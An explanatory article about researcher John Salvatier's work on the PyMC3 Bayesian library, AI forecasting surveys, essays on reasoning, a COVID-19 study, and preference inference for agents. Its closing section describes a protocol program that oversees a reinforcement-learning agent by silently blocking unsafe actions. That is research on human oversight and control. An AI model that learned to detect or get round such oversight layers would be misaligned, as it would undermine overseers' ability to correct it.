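# John Salvatier's work on PyMC3, AI forecasting and reinforcement learning

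## Career and public writing

John Salvatier is a software engineer and researcher whose best-known technical work is PyMC3, a Python library for Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference means using data to update a probability distribution over unknown quantities. PyMC3 lets scientists do this by specifying a statistical model, without writing the algorithm that fits it. Salvatier was the first author of the 2016 paper on the library. In the same year he helped survey machine learning researchers about when machines might do all human work, and he worked on ways for a person to oversee an AI system while it learns. He has also written a few essays about how people reason.

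PyMC3's developers now call the library PyMC, and part of their current introduction to it is based on the 2016 paper. AI Impacts, the research project behind the AI forecasting survey, ran a larger one in 2023, and Salvatier was again a co-author.

### From engineering to AI forecasting

Salvatier begins the short history on his website in 2007, when he "found the Sequences and fell in love". The Sequences are a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who was then publishing them on the blog Overcoming Bias. The essays later moved to a new forum, LessWrong, and the people around the forum and the essays came to call themselves the rationality community. Salvatier writes that he later fell in love with that community too, and with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most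 good.

Salvatier holds two bachelor's degrees from the University of Washington, one in chemical engineering and one in paper science and engineering, according to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit where he now teaches. The projects he features on GitHub include an engineering tool, scikits.bvp_solver, which gives Python users access to an existing program for two-point boundary value problems. These are differential equations with known conditions at both ends of an interval instead of all at the start. A simple example is finding the temperature along a metal rod when the temperature at each end is known.

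By 2015 Salvatier was working for Amazon. That year he gave a talk on PyMC3 at PyData, a data-analysis conference. His speaker profile, *John Salvatier*, mentions a background in "finance, engineering and statistics" and heavy involvement in effective altruism. In July 2015 he and two co-authors posted a first version of the PyMC3 paper, *Probabilistic Programming in Python using PyMC* (Salvatier, Wiecki and Fonnesbeck, 2015).

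His EA work in these years was local and practical. In comments on the movement's online forum, collected in *All of John_Salvatier's Comments + Replies*, Salvatier introduces himself as an organizer of the Seattle group and an enthusiast for Bayesian statistics. The group had discussed criticisms of EA and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and had held a dinner with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on such risks. Salvatier thought meeting people face to face mattered a good deal, and wrote that it had led him to donate substantially more than he otherwise would have.

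Salvatier moved into AI research that autumn. On 24 November, *Recently at AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced that he and Stephanie Zolayvar had recently joined AI Impacts "to try out research". AI Impacts, co-founded by Katja Grace, gathers evidence on the future and effects of AI. Salvatier gives no reason for the move in his website's history or in his forum comments. The final PyMC3 paper, *Probabilistic programming in Python using PyMC3* (Salvatier, Wiecki and Fonnesbeck, 2016), came out in April 2016 and gave his affiliation as AI Impacts in Berkeley.

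Grace was his main collaborator on the surveys. His other recurring co-author was Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher then at the University of Oxford. With Evans and others, he wrote an online book on modeling agents as programs and two 2016 workshop papers on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn high total reward.

### Stairs, boiling water and getting stuck

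Salvatier's most discussed essay, *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (May 2017), opens with building basement stairs and is not overtly about AI or statistics. The job looks simple, requiring two long parallel boards, some shorter boards for the steps, and a pair of angle brackets to hold up each step. In practice, the long boards need a slanted cut at both ends, and there is no obvious way to mark the slant. The boards also aren't straight, because mills cut lumber while it is wet and it warps as it dries. Brackets that sat exactly on their pencil lines twist out of place when the screws go in slightly crooked. Drilling guide holes first would have prevented that, but a screw follows its old hole, so the builder has to shift each bracket by an inch or so. Screws longer than two inches come out through the top of the step, where someone will tread on them.

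Salvatier claims that people hit the same kind of snags when first growing vegetables or using an unfamiliar software package as they do when building stairs. After some practice, the task seems to have been simple all along, and they blame the early trouble on their own failings. He thinks programming feels especially fiddly only because programmers do new things more often than most people.

His next example, the boiling point of water, shows that physics can be untidy too. Suppose someone in the early 1800s wants to find the boiling point with an unmarked thermometer. Small bubbles gather on the pot while the water is still cool enough to touch. Later they rise in patches, with a hiss, and then the whole surface churns. It is not clear which of these stages should count as boiling. Water also boils at a higher temperature in glass than in metal. If the experimenter cleans the glass with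 sulfuric acid, the water gets hotter still and then boils in little explosions, because bubbles need a rough spot or a trapped pocket of gas to start from, and a very clean vessel has few. A drop of water between two other liquids can reach at least 300 °C without boiling.

Salvatier adds that some details decide whether a project works, since the amount of detail does not by itself get anyone stuck. Because boards warp, tracing a cut against the real board is more accurate than calculating it. A rocket weighs far less empty than full, so one that cannot throttle its engine down very low cannot hover. To land, it must reach zero speed at exactly the moment it meets the ground. He also argues that people can encounter a crucial detail and see only noise. In the early days of thermometry, thermometers containing brandy and other spirits were common, and some people considered spirits as a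 standard fluid. Physicists realized only in the eighteenth century, through careful work by the Swiss physicist Jean-André De Luc, that alcohol thermometers are highly nonlinear and that their readings vary with the alcohol's concentration, which is itself hard to measure.

Salvatier's main point is about attention. Before people notice a detail, it is invisible to them, and they cannot search for it because they do not know what to look for. Soon after they notice it, it becomes what Salvatier calls transparent. They absorb it into their sense of how things work, as they do the knack of riding a bicycle, and stop seeing it. People therefore have trouble seeing both the details they have missed and those they have mastered, and nothing in their experience shows them that they have missed something. This applies to the best experts in a field as much as to anyone.

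Salvatier's own example is an argument over how to mark that slanted cut. He wanted to work out the angle with trigonometry, while a fellow builder insisted on tracing it. Salvatier had seen a real difficulty with tracing that the builder had not appreciated, but he had not appreciated that a diagram ignores the shape of the actual wood. Neither got his point across, and they stayed annoyed for three hours. Salvatier sees something similar in disputes over climate change. When asked what would change their minds, people on either side tend to name a huge discovery, such as proof that their side had faked all its data. He suggests that doubt is more likely to come from many smaller mistakes, which their colleagues do not want to talk about and which they will miss unless they pay close attention.

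This diagnosis is persuasive, though Salvatier supports it with well-chosen cases and does not try to count how often experts get stuck in this way. His remedy is weaker. He advises readers to look for details they would normally pass over, such as what the seams in a road imply about how workers built it, or which remark saved a meeting from being useless. That may well be a good habit, but De Luc succeeded through careful work on one particular question, and being observant in general might not have been enough. Salvatier also writes that he has "mostly fixed" the problem for himself. The rest of the essay gives reason to doubt this, since a person who was still stuck would presumably feel the same way.

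Readers on LessWrong picked up both weaknesses when they discussed *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*. One suggested that "mostly fixed" might be an example of Salvatier getting stuck again. Another found the essay important but did not know what to do next, and Salvatier replied that he was still figuring out what to tell people. A third doubted his explanation of programming and guessed that software is fiddly because programmers stack abstractions. Others saw a resemblance to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words.

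Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer who often cites Salvatier's essay with approval, has raised the more basic doubt that reality may contain less detail than Salvatier supposed. In *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, written in February 2024, the week OpenAI unveiled the video generator Sora and Google launched Gemini 1.5, Rao presented a video of a stormy sea on a rocky coast. The video was made without a camera or an AI model, using code short enough to fit in a tweet. The code adds together wave patterns, each rotated and 0.7 times the size of the one before. Rao thought there was a decent case that the video holds no more than 280 characters' worth of information, although he noted that the code also calls on existing libraries.

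Rao's short answer to the question in the title is "No, but it's kinda complicated." That seems right, and much of the complication comes from the word "detail". Information theorists measure the content of an object by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and by that measure the video contains very little. But the program produces a plausible sea, not an actual one, so it would not help a sailor who needs to know where the rocks are. Salvatier means detail that matters to someone trying to do something. He had also already granted that physical laws tend to be simple and said that the complexity lies in how they play out, so a short formula with an intricate result fits his view fairly well. One LessWrong reader had come to the same view from the Mandelbrot set, a shape whose endless fine structure comes from a very simple rule. Seeing how simple the rule was had convinced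 this reader that people probably cannot know everything.

Rao's example does cast some doubt on the word "universal", though, because how much detail matters depends on the purpose. A few lines of code are enough to make something that merely looks like the sea, just as "water boils at 100 °C" is enough for cooking pasta. Salvatier partly concedes this when he says that for simple tasks, which people have been doing for a long time, it is often enough to pick up the details along the way. His warning is for people attempting things that nobody yet knows to be possible.

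### Mistaking a conclusion for its argument

In an earlier essay, *The "I Already Get It" Slide*, Salvatier described a similar blindness to other people's reasons. His examples come from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, had compared the intuitions behind two approaches to the problem. One came from Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, and the other from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

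According to Taylor, Christiano's approach assumes that almost every technical problem is either solvable or impossible for a good reason. A researcher should therefore alternate between proposing obvious solutions and looking for reasons why a whole class of solutions must fail. For alignment, that means aiming for a very good solution, such as a safe AI that can compete with systems whose builders ignored safety, until a fundamental obstruction turns up. Finding one would suggest which easier version of the problem to try and help persuade others that safe AI can win out only if developers coordinate.

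Salvatier at first agreed with the strategy that Christiano considered central. It looked like other respectable ways of solving problems, and he felt he understood it. Then he realized that this resemblance could not be why Christiano considered it central. He had found the conclusion not crazy and assumed he also knew the argument for it. When he tried to guess the argument, he came up with something about the history of theoretical computer science, where hard and confusing problems had always turned out either to be possible or to have some very revealing flaw. He left blanks for the examples and for the features that alignment shares with those problems. He expected Christiano's actual reasoning to be different, and added that the argument did not yet convince him.

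Salvatier reasoned the same way about MIRI, whose researchers put great weight on what Taylor calls cognitive reductions. This means working out what algorithm in the mind would make a question seem confusing, which may dissolve the confusion. Salvatier already mildly agreed that this was useful, but he did not think that agreeing more strongly would lead anyone to build a whole research strategy around it. He concluded that he must be missing another argument, and that if he debated MIRI without noticing this, they would keep repeating themselves.

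He sides with neither camp on how to do alignment research, and is interested instead in what people lose when they miss the reasons. Someone who has only the conclusion cannot tell why this strategy should be better than many similar ones. Salvatier estimates that checking it from scratch would take at least a few months of work in computer science theory, but someone who has absorbed the intuition behind it can often check it against a few well-chosen examples.

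The argument depends on his stated premise that the other person is about as reasonable as oneself. Given that premise, it makes sense to expect that the other person has a reason one has not heard. He goes further when he says that Christiano's reason is "almost certainly" valuable. Researchers can also come to see a method as central because they are good at it or because their colleagues use it, and in those cases there may be less of an argument to find. Still, asking takes little effort, and the advice would be sound even if the hidden reason were often poor.

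### The 2017 break and the work at CFAR

The same year, Salvatier had what he calls "a crisis of faith" over both the rationality community and EA, and stopped believing that either could work. His one-sentence explanation is that a kind of "right-hemisphere metacognition" seemed to be missing there, or at least in short supply. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, but he does not define "right-hemisphere". Writers who contrast the brain's hemispheres, such as the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, usually associate the right with broad attention to context and to what people leave unsaid, and the left with narrow, explicit analysis. If Salvatier means something similar, his complaint has much in common with his two essays, although he does not make the connection himself.

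He writes little about the time since, only that he has been "making friends with similar threads to mine". He also co-authored a 2020 study in *Science* on government measures against COVID-19 and collaborated with Grace again on the 2023 survey, so he still worked with people from the communities after losing faith in them.

By late 2025 Salvatier was also teaching for CFAR, which Anna Salamon and three others founded in 2012 to teach techniques for clearer thinking. CFAR's *Mission* page lists its current workshop staff as around eight part-time curriculum developers. In the 2025 year-end post *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon, CFAR's executive director, calls the center one of the major co-creators of the Bay Area rationalist community. She also writes that its instructors used to claim more authority than they had earned, and judged guests too much by their likely usefulness to AI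 safety or as donors. She describes the present CFAR as an experiment and not an EA organization. Changes like these may have made it possible for Salvatier to work there, but the criticisms are Salamon's, and he may have had other reasons.

Salvatier wrote one section of the post, about "hearty faith", which he distinguishes from ordinary good faith. Hearty faith means paying attention to many kinds of integrity at once. Between it and bad faith, which is lying or fraud, he puts "lousy faith", in which people keep their integrity in a few respects and neglect the rest. His favorite example is the teacher who answers a child's "can I go to the bathroom?" with "I don't know, can you?" A subtler one is the person who tells no lies but takes a narrow, incurious view of what someone else means. He thinks serious conversations need hearty faith when the participants' pictures of the world are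 messy and much of what matters is hard to put into words. He judges such conversations like experiments, by whether they reveal something substantial, whatever the outcome.

His counterexample is a well-known debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly. Salvatier allows that it may have been serious research, or good exposition for an audience, but he thinks each man used the other as a foil for stating his own view more clearly. In the kind of conversation Salvatier wants, one person would spend long stretches mainly trying to understand the other, well enough to state the other's position as its holders would. He had recommended something very similar eight years earlier in the case of Christiano and MIRI.

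He also taught a class on pride at CFAR's November 2025 workshop. *More details on CFAR's new workshops* places the class in a new part of the curriculum on "who-ness", a deliberately loose word for pride, spark or a sense of authorship. The staff say they have no technical concept for it yet. They start from familiar observations, such as that people often have more energy for a project after somebody notices a telling detail they worked hard on. On his website, Salvatier argues for a "proper pride" that rests on appreciation and goes together with humility. There is little evidence so far on whether this kind of teaching works. Salamon reports good responses in the November exit surveys, but says CFAR has not tested most of its material in randomized trials.

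Salvatier now says little about software or forecasting on his website. He introduces himself as someone who loves words and "the implicit", and he calls words the soil of the philosophies that people live by. The blog is "a rusty place" where he has posted essays. Other people run PyMC3. CFAR held a further workshop in early 2026 and scheduled another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October of that year.

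## PyMC3 and automatic Bayesian inference

PyMC3 automates Bayesian inference, and a coin is enough to show what that involves. Let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads, and suppose it lands heads 7 times in 10 flips. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknowns after taking the data into account:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The prior, p(θ), describes what the analyst believed about θ before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability of getting these data if θ had a particular value. The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

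A uniform prior treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The posterior is then proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is a Beta(8,4) distribution. Its mean is 8/12, or 2/3, slightly below the observed 70% because the prior pulls the estimate toward one half. Its standard deviation is about 0.13, so ten flips leave considerable uncertainty about θ.

For the coin, the denominator is exactly 1/11. Most models have no exact formula for the denominator, because it is an integral over all the unknowns at once. Trying 100 values of each unknown takes 100 calculations for one unknown and a million for three. One example in the PyMC3 paper has more than 400 unknowns, so this approach would take over 10⁸⁰⁰ calculations.

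Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods avoid the integral by approximating a distribution with a long chain of linked random samples. The classic version, the Metropolis algorithm, proposes a small random move and compares the posterior density at the old and new points. It always accepts a move to a higher density, and accepts a move to a lower one with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old. The denominator of the posterior is the same at both points, so it cancels. With the coin, the algorithm always accepts a move from θ = 0.5 to 0.6, and accepts the reverse move about 55% of the time. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

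Random moves work badly when there are many unknowns, because most directions lead to improbable values and the chain has to take tiny steps. Samplers that follow the slope of the posterior do much better. Salvatier made this the selling point of his 2015 talk, *Bayesian inference with PyMC 3*, promising in the abstract that models with thousands of parameters would be easy to fit.

### How PyMC3 fits a model

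Probabilistic programming means writing a statistical model as code and letting general-purpose software do the inference. In PyMC3, the coin model looks like this:

```python
import pymc3 as pm

with pm.Model():
    theta = pm.Uniform("theta", 0, 1)
    heads = pm.Binomial("heads", n=10, p=theta, observed=7)
    trace = pm.sample(2000)
```

The first line inside the block declares the prior, and the second declares the likelihood. The argument `observed=7` marks the number of heads as data, so the sampler varies only `theta`. Users can add, multiply and index such variables to build larger models.

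Until the call to `sample`, the code only describes how the variables depend on one another. PyMC3 passes that description to Theano, a library that researchers widely used for deep learning at the time. Theano simplifies the calculation, translates it into C and compiles it to machine code. It also works out the gradient of the log posterior (its slope in each direction) by applying the chain rule of calculus to every operation in the model, so the user doesn't have to differentiate anything.

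A sampler that follows slopes can take a step that carries θ below 0 or above 1. PyMC3 therefore works with the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which can be any real number. For variables that only have to be positive, it works with the logarithm. Changing the scale stretches some regions and squeezes others, so the software multiplies the density by a correction factor, which is θ(1 − θ) for the log-odds. Abril-Pla, Andreani, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *PyMC*, derive the equivalent correction for the logarithm.

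On the log-odds scale, the log posterior for the coin is 8 log θ + 4 log(1 − θ) plus a constant, and its gradient is 8 − 12θ. At θ = 0.5 the gradient is 2, which pushes the sampler toward higher θ. The gradient reaches zero at θ = 2/3 and is negative beyond that. Without the change-of-variables correction, the gradient would be 7 − 10θ, and the samples would come from the wrong distribution, with a mean of 0.7.

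Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method from physics introduced in 1987, uses these gradients to make long moves that still have a good chance of being accepted. It treats the current point as a ball on a frictionless surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push and follows its path in small steps. In each step, it uses the gradient to update the momentum by half a step, moves the ball, and then updates the momentum by another half step using the gradient at the new point.

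Suppose the ball starts at θ = 0.5, where the log-odds are 0, with no momentum, and the step size is 0.5. The gradient there is 2, so the first half step raises the momentum to 0.5, which carries the ball to log-odds of 0.25, or θ ≈ 0.56. The gradient at that point is about 1.25, and the second half step raises the momentum to about 0.81. After several such steps, the algorithm accepts or rejects the endpoint with a Metropolis-style test, which corrects for the error from using finite steps. Each path begins with a new random push, so the sampler explores the whole posterior instead of just climbing to its peak.

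HMC is sensitive to the length of these paths. Paths that are too short amount to a random walk, and paths that are too long waste computation by curving back to where they began. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman published in 2014, extends each path until it starts to double back and then picks a point along it. NUTS also automatically adjusts the step size during a tuning phase.

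In 2016 users still had to do some of the setup. NUTS needs a rough idea of how wide the posterior is in each direction, and PyMC3 estimated this from the curvature at a point the user supplied, often the posterior's peak. Salvatier and colleagues warn that poor scaling can slow NUTS almost to a stop. By the first full release in January 2017, PyMC3 chose the sampler and starting values automatically. Fonnesbeck (2017), in *The First Release of PyMC3*, estimated that moderately complex models which had needed 50,000 to 100,000 iterations now typically needed 2,000 to 3,000. The time saved is proportionally smaller than the drop in iterations, because each NUTS iteration evaluates the gradient many times.

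NUTS needs gradients, so PyMC3 falls back on Metropolis for discrete unknowns, such as the year in which something changed. NUTS is also unavailable if the model contains custom code that Theano cannot differentiate. Sampling can fail if the posterior has several separate peaks, because a chain may spend its whole run near one of them. Analysts usually run several chains and check that they agree, but this will not reveal a peak that every chain has missed. MCMC becomes slow on very large datasets, so the 2017 release added variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by optimization. It is faster, but Fonnesbeck notes that the approximation can be unacceptably poor for some applications.

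### The 2016 paper

The paper by Salvatier, Thomas Wiecki and Christopher Fonnesbeck is mainly a tutorial. Its central claim is that people without specialized knowledge of fitting algorithms can use PyMC3 to fit complex models. At the time, the authors knew of only two other probabilistic programming packages with HMC, Stan and LaplacesDemon.

Salvatier and his coauthors' first case study estimates how the volatility of the US stock market changed during the 2008 financial crisis. The model gives each trading day its own volatility, which follows a random walk from the previous day's, and these daily values make up most of the 400-odd unknowns. The posterior's peak was not a usable starting point for sampling, because the density there is infinite. They instead fixed two of the unknowns, found the peak for the rest, drew 100 samples to reach a better region, and restarted from there to draw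 the 2,000 samples they kept. This required some expertise, although PyMC3 is meant to spare users such details. The fitted volatility rises sharply during the crisis, as expected.

The second case study estimates the year in which coal mining disasters in Britain became less frequent, using annual counts from 1851 onward. The counts for two years are missing, and PyMC3 treats them as further unknowns. NUTS samples the disaster rates before and after the change, while Metropolis samples the year of the change and the missing counts. Running 10,000 iterations took 6.9 seconds. The change could plausibly have happened anywhere in a span of about ten years, with most of the probability in five of them.

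Both examples show that the software can fit awkward models, but they give little evidence of its accuracy. The authors write that NUTS "correctly infers the posterior distribution with ease" in the stock market example, but they don't compare the result with another method. The introductory example, a regression on simulated data, has known answers, but an error in the published code made the second predictor exactly one fifth of the first, so the data could not separate their effects. Two optimizers still returned estimates for the second coefficient, 0.29 and 0.04, when the true value was 2.5. The error was in the example, not in PyMC3, and the authors corrected the code that August.

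The reviewers, whose reports PeerJ has published, had already asked for more than demonstrations. One wanted data on running time and accuracy over ten or more repetitions. Both doubted that the paper counted as research, and one described it as documentation that closes a "practice gap" instead of a gap in knowledge, but the publisher ruled that it was in scope. One reviewer also objected to the term "probabilistic programming" in the title. The reviewer took it to mean languages that can express any computation, including recursive models and programs that write programs, and saw PyMC3 as only a convenient way to build graphical models. The authors kept the term and cited several more expressive languages, including WebPPL, which Salvatier and Evans used for their book on modeling agents. The reviewer had a point about expressiveness, but most scientists who fit regressions and time series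 do not need recursion.

### Salvatier's share and the library's later life

PyMC was about nine years old when Salvatier began to rebuild it. Fonnesbeck had started it in 2003 for his own use, while he was a postdoctoral fellow. Version 2 came out in January 2009, with David Huard and Anand Patil as co-developers. It relied mainly on Metropolis sampling and did its heavy computation in Fortran, which many users found inconvenient to install. In the manual's conclusion, the developers thanked eight users, including Salvatier, for help with that release.

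According to PyMC's own history, Salvatier began thinking about gradient-based samplers in 2011 and wrote an experimental package, mcex, to try out his ideas. The next year the team invited him to re-engineer PyMC around Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This led the team to adopt Theano and rewrite PyMC completely, and they released the first alpha version in June 2015.

Salvatier's 2015 PyData speaker page describes him as the "primary author of PyMC3", though speakers often supply their own profiles. Fonnesbeck, who founded the project, called the redesign "primarily the product of the vision and work of John Salvatier" in his announcement. This is better evidence because Fonnesbeck had no obvious reason to play down his own part.

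Ecosyste.ms, which tracks the *pymc* repository, credits Salvatier with 642 of its 9,301 commits (recorded changes) as of 2025, or about 7%. Several contributors appear under more than one name. After combining these, Salvatier ranks fourth, behind Fonnesbeck with about 1,330, Patil with about 1,050 and Ricardo Vieira with 836. But the total goes back to PyMC 2 and includes years of work before and after Salvatier's, and a commit can be anything from a spelling correction to a new sampler. Most likely, he conceived the PyMC3 rewrite and built much of its early core, and other people have written most of the library as a whole.

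Stan, the closest rival, also offers NUTS and transforms bounded variables automatically. Its users write models in a separate language, which the software compiles into C++, while PyMC3 users write models in Python and can inspect and change them with familiar tools. PyMC3 can also sample discrete unknowns directly, whereas Stan users have to sum over them by hand.

Relying on Theano became a problem almost at once, because its developers announced in 2017 that they would stop work on it. The PyMC team considered moving to Google's TensorFlow, but in 2020 decided to maintain its own copy of Theano, which it later renamed Aesara. PyTensor, which later split from Aesara, is built for PyMC and is no longer meant to support deep learning. Abril-Pla and colleagues described the resulting PyMC library in a 2023 paper with fourteen authors, including Fonnesbeck and Wiecki but not Salvatier.

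The library remains active. Version 6.0, described in PyMC's *What's Changed*, came out in 2026 and by default compiles models with Numba, a tool that turns Python into machine code, instead of through C. If the user has installed nutpie, a separate implementation of NUTS, PyMC now uses it for sampling. Version 6.4 followed on 1 November. Other software now fills Theano's role in Salvatier's design, but the role has changed little. A user still declares a model in Python, and a compiler still supplies the gradients to NUTS.

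### An application to COVID-19

Salvatier co-authored a COVID-19 study that needed this kind of automatic Bayesian inference. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann et al., 2020) estimated how much each of eight government measures had slowed the first wave of the pandemic in 41 countries, most of them European. The outcome was the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects.

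Many governments introduced several measures within days of each other, which makes the effects hard to separate. The study relied on differences between countries in the timing and order of the measures. For any two measures, the data contained an average of 504 country-days when only one was in force. Two authors independently looked up the dates for every country, and paid contractors then entered them again.

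The model starts from each country's R without any measures and multiplies it by a factor for each measure in force. A measure that cuts R by 38%, for example, multiplies it by 0.62. A measure's effect can differ somewhat between countries. The model then links R to reported cases and deaths, allowing for average delays of about 11 days from infection to a confirmed case and 22 days to death. The analysis covers 22 January to 30 May 2020, but stops earlier in countries that lifted a measure before then.

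| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% prediction interval | Result in 206 alternative analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% | moderate in 81% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% | moderate in 66% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% | large in 99% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% | moderate in 58% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% | moderate in 98% |
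| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% | large in 96% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% | small in 96% |

Schools and universities share one of the table's seven rows because most countries closed them at almost the same time, so the authors could estimate only their joint effect. The effects listed for stricter limits on gatherings and businesses include those of the looser limits. The intervals are wide partly because they allow for differences between countries. A negative value would mean that R went up. In the last column, "small" means a reduction below 17.5% and "large" one above 35%.

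Without any measures, R averaged 3.3. Closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people would bring it to 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or about 0.97, just low enough for the epidemic to shrink. The authors therefore suggest that some countries could have managed without a stay-at-home order. Earlier studies had found a large effect for lockdowns, but their definition of lockdown included several other measures.

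Earlier work had also shown that estimates of this kind can depend heavily on arbitrary modeling choices. Brauner and colleagues tested for this with the 206 alternative analyses, in which they left out countries, changed the assumed delays and altered the model's structure. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* (2021), Banholzer and colleagues applied their own model to the same data. They found generally smaller effects but a very similar ranking, so the ranking deserves more trust than the percentages.

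A different objection is that people may have become more careful on their own. If they did so when schools closed, the model's estimate for closures could include the effect of that extra caution. The authors tested this by removing known measures one at a time and by adding others from a separate dataset, and the results stayed fairly stable. They concede that these checks cannot rule out the problem. They also warn that the estimates do not predict what happens when a government lifts a measure, since schools can reopen with smaller classes and other precautions.

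The study very probably used PyMC3. The main text cites Hoffman and Gelman's paper on NUTS for its MCMC algorithm, and the PyMC3 paper appears later in the reference list, among works that the main text does not cite and that most likely belong to the supplementary methods. Salvatier is fifth of nineteen authors on the article and also on the published code and data, but we can't tell from his place in the list or the choice of software whether he worked on the model, the data or something else.

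## Modeling agents and human oversight of reinforcement learning

In 2016 and 2017, Salvatier worked with Owain Evans and others on agents that plan or learn, and on how people can guide them. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. In the taxi problem, a standard test for reinforcement learning (RL), the agent drives around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger. The state is everything about the situation that matters to the task, here the positions of the taxi and the passenger. The actions are moving one square, picking up the passenger and dropping them off. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an RL agent tries to find the best one. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision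 process (MDP).

It is easy to reward an agent for delivering a passenger, but much harder to write down a reward for driving safely through a busy city or holding an enjoyable conversation. An agent can also do damage before it has learned what the reward penalizes. The joint projects all address some part of these problems.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Daniel Filan, is partly about inferring people's preferences from their choices. It teaches readers to write an agent as a short program and then use Bayesian inference to find the preferences that best explain its behavior. The code is in WebPPL, which is based on JavaScript, and readers can edit and run it in a browser.

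In an early example, Tom is choosing between two restaurants. A bad meal has a utility (the book's usual word for reward) of −10 for him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant is bad on 20% of nights, good on 60% and spectacular on 20%, so its expected utility is 3.2. The French restaurant is bad on 5% of nights, good on 90% and spectacular on 5%, so its expected utility is 5.3, and a perfectly rational Tom always chooses it.

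Real people are less consistent, so the authors mostly use the softmax rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, EU(a) is its expected utility, and α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. If α = 2 and two actions have expected utilities of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. With α = 1, Tom eats French about 89% of the time.

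An observer can also use the rule to infer preferences from choices. Suppose α is 2, and a stranger is equally likely to value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 or the other way round. If the stranger picks tea once, the posterior probability that they prefer it is 0.88. If they pick tea again, it rises to 0.98.

When an agent makes a series of decisions, the expected utility of an action includes everything the agent expects to gain afterwards. The program calculates this by simulating the agent's later choices. The number of possible futures grows exponentially, but in small problems the program can store and reuse intermediate results.

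The observer will misjudge what people want if it assumes that they know everything and err only at random. Someone who walks across town to a noodle shop that has closed down probably likes noodles and thought the shop was open. The modeled agents therefore have beliefs, which can be false and which change as the agents observe more.

The book describes Fred, a smoker who knows the health risks, has learned from experience what quitting is like, and still wants to quit. False beliefs therefore do not explain his smoking, and random noise is a poor explanation because his smoking is so predictable. The book models such behavior with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 2, $110 in 31 days is worth $1.75 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $1.64, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth its full value and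 the $110 only about $37, so the agent takes the $100.

An example about procrastination shows the effect of ignoring such biases. A simulated agent has ten days to do a task and leaves it until the last minute. One model of the agent assumes it is rational apart from softmax noise, while a broader model also allows for hyperbolic discounting. With two days left, the rational model gives a probability of only 0.005 that the agent will do the work at the last minute, since a rational agent that cared would have done it already. The broader model gives about 0.2. When the agent does finish the task, the only explanation under the rational model is that the agent wanted the reward a great deal and had been acting almost at random.

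The agent in this example is invented, and the broader model includes the right explanation among its options from the start. The example therefore shows that a wrong assumption can do harm, but not that the broader model would lead to correct inferences about real people. Allowing for more kinds of agent can also leave the observer less certain. Someone who keeps choosing chocolate over an unknown prize that may be champagne or nothing may love chocolate, expect the prize to be nothing, or not plan far enough ahead to see the point of finding out what it is.

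Before the book, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had written biases into agent programs in much the same way in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Evans worked, said the book's aim was to teach readers to build richer models of human planning. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a resource page from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), lists the book as further material, which is slight evidence that it was used in teaching.

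### A program between the agent and its environment

Even if people can convey what they want, they may need to stop an agent that has not learned it yet. Many earlier methods for guiding an agent each worked with only one learning algorithm, so researchers had to adapt them whenever they changed the agent. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Abel, Salvatier and colleagues instead treated the agent as a black box and put a "protocol program" between it and the environment.

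All communication between the agent and its environment goes through this program. It can alter the states and rewards sent to the agent, and it can pass on, replace or withhold the agent's actions. It can also request human input at any point.

Action pruning means blocking bad actions. In one example, an agent on a grid earns +1 for reaching a goal and −200 for stepping into lava. When it tries to step into the lava, the program sends nothing to the environment. The agent receives the same state as before and a reward of −200 or lower, with no sign that anyone intervened, and becomes less likely to try the move again. The program also stores the blocked action so the person does not have to block it again.

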